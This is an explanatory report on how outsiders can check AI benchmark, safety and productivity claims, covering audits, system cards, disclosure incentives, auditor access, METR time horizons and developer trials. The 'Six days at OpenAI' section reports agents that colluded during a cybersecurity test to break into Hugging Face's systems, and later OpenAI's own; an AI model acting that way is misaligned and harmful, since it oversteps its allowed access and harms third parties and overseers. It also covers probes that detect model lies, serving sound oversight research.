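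These audits take longer when the documentation is poor. Of the 72 settings that Berriche and colleagues needed for the eight benchmarks, 44 could not be reproduced from the documentation alone. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi) describes similar gaps in the papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. It scores each paper from 0 to 1 on how well it reports each of five things: the benchmark version, the scaffold, the model settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent benchmark papers gives the cost of running the models.

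One person did the scoring in a single pass, so individual marks could easily change. A low mark shows only that a paper leaves things out, and the benchmark may still be sound. But an auditor has to reconstruct whatever the paper omits before checking the benchmark itself.

### Do small errors change the rankings?

Many benchmark users reply that they mainly want to know which model is better, and that errors in a few percent of the tasks rarely change the ranking. If every model fails the same impossible tasks, each loses the same number of points and the order stays the same. METR itself says its results are no reason to stop comparing models with benchmarks.

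The argument is sound for large gaps. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, they can add at most five points to a model's lead, even if it passes all of them and its rival fails them all. A model that leads by eight points must therefore also be ahead on the sound tasks. Berriche and colleagues' results give this some support, since a single scale from weak to strong accounts for 95% of the variation in scores across their 23 tasks.

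At the top of a leaderboard, though, the gaps between entries are often smaller than the share of faulty tasks. According to work cited by Zhu and colleagues, the 5.2% of tasks that accept wrong code made 24% of the top 50 positions on SWE-bench Verified incorrect. That figure slightly overstates the problem, because one entry that drops ten places also moves ten others up by one. Still, a company that announces first place by a point or two can't rely on small errors cancelling out.

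Rankings are also unreliable when a fault affects some models more than others. For example, stopping at a line break lowers scores only for models that write one early, and only models that trained on leaked solutions benefit from them. When Berriche and colleagues ran all ten models through one standard set-up, nine moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. On the smallest test, with 100 questions, the new ranking was closer to the reverse of the original than to the original. Some of these changes reflect choices the team had to make where the benchmarks' creators had left details open.

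In a similar case, METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model completes half the time. GPT-5 came second of five models under the benchmark's tests, at 39 minutes, but tied for last under the maintainers' decisions, at two minutes. METR warns that these estimates are noisy, but it also found that GPT-5's code quality, which the tests don't measure, was well below that of the Anthropic models.

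An accurate ranking of models is not enough for someone who needs the score itself. A manager who reads that a model fixes 80% of bugs and plans a team around that figure may be badly wrong, because the score can be inaccurate even when the ranking is perfect.

### Errors in the audits

Auditors make mistakes too, and SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it is to tell which audit was wrong. In 2024 three developers passed every one of its 500 tasks as fair, but in 2026 other engineers reported serious faults in 82 of them. Either the first group missed many faults or the second was too strict.

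In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the mistakes in their own audit of five safety benchmarks, which they ran on two small models. They used a common method in which an auditor edits each question and checks whether the score changes. The score should stay the same if only the layout has changed, but may need to change if the meaning has. The researchers found seven faults in their software, any of which could have changed their main results.

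On two of the benchmarks, one type of edit never reached the models. The software changed the answer labels, but the scoring code used its own copy of the question. The scores didn't change, so the models would have seemed completely unaffected by layout. On a test of social stereotypes, one model appeared to score 99% for fairness, but the software had the answers reversed and the model had chosen the stereotype almost every time.

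Li and colleagues introduced one of the seven faults while fixing another. Their new scoring program searched for two answer words among the model's 50 most likely next words. On most questions neither word was there, so the program used a default answer, and the results showed no effect of layout. They noticed the fault only because they read the raw probabilities.

This was one team and one kind of audit, so it can't show how often audits go wrong. Other auditors have made smaller slips. In the disclosure audit, the text gives all eight agent papers half marks for identifying their benchmark, but the table gives one of them, AgentBench, full marks. Readers can catch the discrepancy because the paper prints every mark.

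Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a log of each fault, how they found it and how much it changed the results. Ganhotra asks leaderboard operators for something similar, plus a second score on the tasks that pass an audit. Either proposal would make an audit much cheaper to check. An outside engineer with OpenAI's 138 verdicts could reread twenty tasks in a day or two and see how often the verdicts are right, without anyone paying for another 828 reviews.

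## What AI companies report about their own tests, and what outsiders can check

Anyone with enough time can audit a public benchmark, because they can read its tasks and scoring program. AI companies run many of their safety tests on private tasks and unreleased models, and publish only a summary. Many of these tests support claims that a model lacks a certain capability, such as the ability to develop new biological weapons.

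### How a company rules out a dangerous ability

Companies publish most rule-out claims in system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one, CB-2, if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

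Cheap tests can support such a judgement only while models fail them. A model that can't answer written questions about laboratory work almost certainly can't replace a specialist, so the company can stop testing. If the model answers them all, it may still be useless for designing a weapon, and the company can find out only by letting people attempt the work with the model's help and having experts grade the results.

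Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of such a trial from Anthropic's November card, with one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare-earth elements. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work. Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2.

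Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher number would have changed it. Without a stated cut-off, an outsider who repeated the whole trial couldn't say whether the result contradicted Anthropic. The estimate of working days had nearly doubled in seven weeks, and readers can't tell whether another doubling would change the decision.

The policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of an earlier Anthropic card. This may suit messy evidence better, but it also leaves outsiders with less to check.

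A company can save money by comparing a new model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rules out CB-2 largely because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several of that model's disqualifying weaknesses. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 5's ability to do AI research, which it found comparable to that of Claude Mythos 5. One such comparison is reasonable, but a long series is riskier, because eight successive 10% improvements would more than double the ability without any single step looking large. Mowshowitz also worries that this method won't catch a sudden jump before it happens.

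Some measurements are too imprecise to show whether a threshold has been crossed. One sign Anthropic looks for is whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's research and development, and the Opus 5.5 card reported no sustained doubling. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that the speed-up inside Anthropic was about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. He thinks Anthropic should have declared its research threshold crossed for Mythos 5.2, but METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether the true figure is above or below 2.

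### Safeguards without an answer

When the decisive trial is too slow or costly, a company can use precautionary classification, applying the safeguards a dangerous model would need without establishing whether its model is dangerous. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies did this in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

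On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Testing this fully would mean attacking systems of that kind, which is risky as well as expensive.

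OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before, after a few days of internal tests. It paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's network access and began monitoring every use of it as an agent, including during training. In September OpenAI (2026) released Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level, so the August precautions were justified.

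Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 was a milder case, because the company did give an answer. It wrote that it held its CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty". It released Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The judgement relied heavily on trials with human experts, and Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities.

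The case for precaution is partly arithmetic. Let p be the chance that the model has the ability, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and S the cost of the safeguards. Applying them makes sense if

p × H > S

Suppose a model has a 10% chance (p) of having a dangerous ability, and safeguards cost $5 million (S). The safeguards are worth applying if they would prevent more than $50 million of harm from a model with the ability. In that case, a perfect trial would save the company the cost of safeguards only if the model turned out to be harmless, so the trial is worth at most (1 − p) × S, or $4.5 million. If the trial would cost more than that, the company should skip it and apply the safeguards. Ruling out an ability can take any number of failed attempts, so the trial will often be the more expensive option.

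This also explains why such claims can stay unresolved for a long time. Once the safeguards are in place, settling the claim would change little, so the company has less reason to pay for it, and the public still doesn't know what the model can do. Readers can also mistake the precaution for a finding. The Opus 5.5 card says that Anthropic "treats" the model as having CB-1 capabilities. This is a decision about safeguards, and it is weaker evidence of those capabilities than a successful demonstration would be.

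Precaution also affects users, since safeguards block some harmless requests. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider margin against attempts to get around its cybersecurity safeguards while it worked on reducing false alarms. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for governments, the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is less severe for companies if they can loosen a safeguard once better evidence arrives, which they can't do with a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

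A harder objection, from the news site gentic.news, is that companies tend to conclude "not crossed" when a threshold is hard to measure, and that intermediate warning levels would push them towards caution instead. Google DeepMind's policy already includes similar alert thresholds, set below the dangerous level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, although Google judged that it was still below the dangerous level. The objection is weaker when safeguards don't depend on the verdict. According to gentic.news, Anthropic introduced protective measures for both CB-1 and CB-2 with Mythos 5, although it had concluded that the model was below CB-2.

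### What silence means

A company also chooses which of its results to publish. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why, under ideal conditions, it would publish all of them. Suppose that every company has tested its model, that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that companies can stay silent but can't lie. If they all stayed silent, buyers would assume that each model had the average score of 50, so every company with a higher score would publish it. Buyers would then assume that the silent companies averaged 25, and those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a company with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers can assume that any silent company scored zero.

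Robert Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of publishing, such as revealing something useful to a rival. Call it c, in the same units as the score, and suppose that companies below some cut-off t stay silent. Buyers then value a silent company at t/2, the average of the silent group. A company exactly at the cut-off gains as much from publishing as from silence, so

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

If publishing costs 10 points, companies that score below 20 stay silent, and buyers can't tell a 3 from a 19. If it costs 30, companies that score below 60 stay silent, including some with above-average models. If it costs 50 or more, no company publishes.

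Buyers may also not know whether a company has a result to hide, a case that Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. If the spread of scores is the same but publishing costs nothing and there is a 50% chance that a company never ran the test, companies that scored below about 41 stay silent, because buyers can't distinguish them from companies with no result.

Both complications apply more to expensive tests than to cheap ones. Readers assume that a leading developer has run the standard coding benchmarks, so leaving one out of an announcement looks bad. They can't assume that it has run a long trial with biologists, and if it has, the details might help someone build a weapon, which gives the company a respectable reason to say little. A company can also stop tracking a risk altogether, as OpenAI did with persuasion in 2025. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026)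 that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

When companies don't publish a result, they therefore affect the record before any outside tester chooses what to check. Reweighting the published results can't correct for this, because nobody outside the companies has a list of the unpublished ones.

### When overclaiming pays

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that buyers could trust whatever a company published. In practice that depends partly on what happens to companies that exaggerate. Let G be the gain from an exaggerated claim, L the loss if someone exposes it, and p the chance of exposure. Exaggerating pays if

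G > p × L

If a company would lose 20 times as much from being caught in a false claim as it would gain from getting away with it, a 5% chance of exposure is enough to remove the expected gain. Outsiders can therefore keep companies honest without checking every claim, which helps when checks are expensive.

But the chance of exposure is lower than the chance of a check, because many checks, like Vals AI's run of GPT-5.2, are inconclusive. If outsiders check one in ten claims that are expensive to verify, and a quarter of those checks would expose an exaggeration, the chance of exposure is 2.5%. The loss from exposure then has to be 40 times the gain from exaggerating to deter exaggeration. For a short test like GPQA Diamond, where most checks would expose an exaggeration, a much smaller loss should be enough.

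Rule-out claims are at the other extreme, because if outsiders can't get the model or the test, their chance of exposing a false claim may be close to zero. The company then has to worry mainly about leaks, accidents and embarrassing results from later testing. Its loss could be enormous if the model helped someone cause a disaster, but a company that believes its model is safe won't expect that loss. The threat of exposure therefore does nothing to correct honest mistakes, which take an actual check to find.

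### Trading access for data and computing

More access to a model makes an auditor's check more likely to settle the question, but companies resist giving it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested whether auditors can make up for limited access with more data or computing. At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees only the model's final answer. Higher levels add the model's raw scores or probabilities, then the numbers in its hidden layers, starting with the layer closest to the output. These layers work out the answer in sequence, each passing a set of numbers to the next.

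Goyal and colleagues simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do the audit. They measured data by the number of queries to the audited model, and computing by the size of the probe. They ran each combination of access, data and computing 64 times to separate real differences from luck.

In the simplest of their three tasks, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, which can be at most 1. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor who collects enough of them can measure it without looking inside the model.

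Access mattered far more when a dishonest developer might be tampering with the evidence. Across 1,500 small models, the probe had to detect whether the developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different one. The measure was the chance that the probe rated a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the final answers, the probe stayed at 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Even with full access, the average probe was far from reliable, because the raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the first hidden layer 0.05 and the middle layer almost nothing.

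For the third task, the researchers used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and the probe had to detect when a reply was a lie. On the same scale, a probe with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. A probe with one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor could therefore get most of the benefit from access to a small part of the model, which a company might grant more readily than full access.

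That result held only for the kind of lie the probe had learned from. With full access and the most data, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds of lies, and more training data often made it slightly worse. This seriously limits a real audit, because the auditor wouldn't know in advance how a model might deceive people. The small models in the other two tasks were also far simpler than any commercial system. A better audit method might achieve more with the same resources.

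None of the three tasks tests a capability claim directly, but they suggest which claims outsiders could check with a bigger budget. A benchmark score resembles the fairness gap because it is an average of outputs, so an outsider with the right model and settings can measure it by paying for more runs. Checking whether a company reported its real results is more like the manipulation task, in which extra queries didn't help without more access. Claims that a model lacks a capability can raise both problems, since an auditor needs many attempts and has to know whether the model is hiding what it can do.

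### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the only outside investigation, which shows how a company's terms can shape a check. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

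The investigators had seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The company's handling of the incident and its plans to prevent another were also out of scope. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI published its own report, but METR didn't see it beforehand, and confirming its claims wasn't part of METR's role.

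OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, except a general description of the terms. It limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets, compared with over 100 in the private version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers can't check this, though METR had negotiated the right to object publicly if the two sides couldn't agree on how to describe an important redaction.

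METR's researchers also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator who depends on future invitations faces this pressure even if the company never asks for a favourable report.

The access was still valuable. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and added more data when the investigators found gaps. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing, more than the listed price of ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra. The investigators had so much material that they used AI agents to do most of the reading, and the agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. With more days on site, people could have checked more of the material themselves, so the investigation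 was limited by time as well as access.

### Why companies limit access

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit outsiders' access. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use even ordinary paid access to extract training data, copy some of a model's abilities or find ways around its safeguards. Deeper access could also expose users' private information. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI fear evaluators who work inside the company might take trade secrets to rivals. The companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

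Deciding what to disclose is hard when a trade secret is also evidence about risk. Details of how a company trained a model, for instance, may be valuable to a competitor and essential for understanding why the model misbehaved. A source told Reuters that these cases lead to arguments and redactions. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' sources said both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

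More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks for evaluators to have full editorial control. It also says evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies, take no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose what access they had. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting secrets by letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They compare this to the access companies already give financial auditors.

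Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before its release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

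On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Even a generous agreement would leave some doubt. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

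### What the law requires

American law leaves most of this to negotiation. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to state how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to involve any. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues explain that the term mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside a test. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test and did not trigger the duty to report.

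The US government replaced a planned mandatory 90-day review of new AI models with a voluntary 30-day window, TNW reports. In August 2026, officials told companies that the government wouldn't publish the framework for these reviews, according to Semafor, so outsiders can't see what a model has to pass. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would add audit requirements. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, wants a civilian agency to oversee AI so that the public can question its work, as Nolan (2026) reports. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all support outside testing before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but that doesn't settle who chooses the testers or controls what they publish.

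The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand the access they need. This power applies to particular models and doesn't guarantee that every important claim gets an outside check. Goyal and colleagues also cite laws that require audits or similar assessments for other purposes, including a New York City law on hiring software and a California law on companion chatbots.

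SB 53 prohibits companies from publishing materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Falsely ruling out a dangerous capability could therefore break the law, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. If the chance of exposure were 5%, that fine alone would deter only false claims worth less than $50,000 to the company. Any stronger deterrence would have to come from damage to the company's reputation and business.

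## Claims that AI matches experts or speeds up their work

To check a claim that a model matches human experts, even an auditor with full access to the model needs experts to compare it with. A score of 80% on a set of research problems could put the model far above the specialists or far below them, depending on how the specialists do on the same problems. Testers call that measured human performance a human baseline. Checking a claim that AI speeds up people's work also requires a baseline, which is the time the same work takes without AI.

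Baselines get more expensive as models improve, because people need longer to do the tasks that still challenge a model. METR (2026) has paid programmers between $50 and $150 an hour in its experiments. At those rates, having three people attempt a ten-minute task costs $25 to $75, and having them attempt a 40-hour task costs $6,000 to $18,000. Failed attempts also cost money but don't produce a completion time.

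A baseline that is too short can also lead to the wrong conclusion. In *RE-Bench*, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven problems in AI research engineering, a total of 568 hours of skilled work. With two hours per problem, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32, they scored twice as high as the agents. Those models are long out of date, but a tester with the budget for only the two-hour comparison would have concluded that AI had overtaken the experts.

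### From human hours to a time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it.

METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task.

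The model then attempts each task six times, producing about 1,000 rollouts. AI models and keyword searches flag possible cheating, and several people review the flagged rollouts. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The analyst picks the h and b that best match the results. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half. The curve also gives horizons for other success rates. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would succeed 80% of the time on two-hour tasks.

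A model with a two-hour horizon may always solve some two-hour tasks and never solve others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires have never seen the project before, so its two-hour tasks are closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to two hours of a professional's ordinary work.

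Equal jumps on this scale aren't equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The human times behind METR's time horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times are all off by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time barely changes in any of these analyses, so METR's data support claims about the speed of progress better than claims that a given model can do, say, twelve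 hours of work. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the trend, but this remains untested.

### Running out of long tasks

METR needs tasks that a model sometimes fails to place it on this scale, and it has repeatedly run short of them. In 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and only 14 tasks fell in that range, according to *How to game the METR plot*. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could train on similar problems, even by accident, and noticeably raise its model's horizon.

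In January METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The larger suite was adequate for only a few weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports that when METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the model solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The real uncertainty is wider, because the long tasks are the most likely to have human times that were guessed rather than measured.

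With so few failures to analyse, choices in the analysis matter more. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR also warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. For example, the list had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

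METR released a new suite on 20 November. The report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

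At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year, and so does the pay for one human attempt at a task of that length. By late 2027 a single attempt would take someone ten weeks, and the model might be obsolete before they finished. Cotra doubts that the measure makes sense at that scale. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split between people, but a project of several months usually consists of many shorter tasks that a team would do in parallel. One of her colleagues has suggested timing teams instead of individuals. This would shorten the wait, but METR would still have to pay every member.

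The new suite also has open-ended tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These current results are a reason not to assume that a model with a week-long horizon can do any week of a researcher's work. The most impressive results are still mostly on tasks that are easy to score.

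### Twenty-four experts and a research budget

A more direct way to check whether a model matches experts is to give both the same problem and resources. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this for one part of AI research: deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. They recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting.

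The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, the same for everyone, writes the code and reports the results. This keeps programming skill out of the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor and up to 120 hours in total.

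The main result is a ratio of computing time. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing time to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt at each task, and at least two experts attempted each one. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The whole range is above 1, which confirms that the model is more efficient than these experts on tasks of this kind. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.68 on the seven tasks it did not refuse, but its range of 0.76 to 3.81 includes values below 1, so it may be better or worse than the experts.

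People accounted for much of the study's cost. A run of Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's attempt, so all 42 of its runs cost less than two human attempts. This helps explain why the study has six runs per task for each model but only about three people per task. With a few more experts, the human baseline might have been noticeably higher.

The study's two measures give different rates of improvement for AI models. The efficiency ratio of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts', ignoring how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months. The tasks were designed to give quick feedback and to be easy to score, which may favour AI. Outsiders can't rerun the study because Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks private.

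### Do AI tools speed up experienced programmers?

Speed-up claims need a different kind of check, because no one can do the same task for the first time twice. Joel Becker, Nate Rush and others at METR ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, as Fortune reports. The developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Apart from chance differences, the two sets of tasks therefore differed only in whether the developers could use AI.

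The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% range of 2% to 39%. They had expected it to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. According to The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore*, they lost time finding and fixing errors, steering the AI and waiting for it.

The tasks took about two hours each and METR paid $150 an hour, so wages alone came to roughly $74,000. The result was still barely distinguishable from no effect. Halving the uncertainty would have taken four times as many tasks and about $300,000 in wages. The trial refutes the claim that AI made those developers faster with the tools of early 2025, but it can't refute the same claim about today's agents, which work very differently.

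METR began a second trial in August 2025 to update its earlier result, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and cut the pay to $50 an hour. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The ranges ran from 38% less to 9% more time for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both included no effect.

By February 2026 METR had concluded that these figures were unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, even for some of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The lower pay probably also affected who signed up. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

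If developers withhold tasks that AI helps with, a trial will underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If the developer withholds 20 of the tasks that AI helps with, the trial covers only 80 tasks and measures a saving of 12.5%. METR thinks its own estimates are too low because developers didn't withhold tasks at random, but it can't say by how much.

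This check is hard to run partly because it requires persuading people to give up a tool they rely on, which gets harder as the tool improves. Higher pay might bring some developers back, but it wouldn't stop them from running several agents at once, which has become a normal way to work.

### Asking people instead

A survey needs no control group and costs a tiny fraction of what a trial costs. In a survey METR published in May 2026, technical workers said AI was making their work 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable, according to a METR chart reproduced by VibeCodeHQ. The second trial's estimates amount to working 1.04 to 1.22 times as fast with AI.

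These figures measure different things, since a programmer who uses AI to do jobs that nobody would otherwise have done may produce more value without finishing any one task sooner. The trial's estimates are also probably too low. A 38% time saving, at the edge of the trial's range, would mean the returning developers worked 1.6 times as fast, which just meets the bottom of the survey's range. But it is hard to put much weight on a survey after the first trial, which compared participants' impressions with their measured times and found that they were wrong about whether AI had helped them at all.

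Companies nevertheless rely on such impressions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that staff are writing more code and running more experiments, and says this fits "the broader impression many of us have internally" that agents meaningfully speed up research. OpenAI adds that overall progress probably won't increase as fast as the amount of code or the number of experiments. It also announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

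Other company data suggest much shorter time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's real work. An extrapolation to September gives the leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

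OpenAI's two claims can both be true. An agent that sometimes completes a three-day task *can* do such work, even if its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is only a few minutes. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible requests, an objection that Naam addresses. If 15% of real requests are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With b equal to 1 in METR's formula, that cuts the 80% horizon to a sixteenth of the 50% horizon, instead of a quarter. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, so impossible requests are much rarer among them than in an office.

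### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A claim that AI speeds up a whole company's research is harder still to check, because nobody can randomly assign half a company to work without AI for a year. METR tried to check such a claim at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR also had surveys of Anthropic's staff (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

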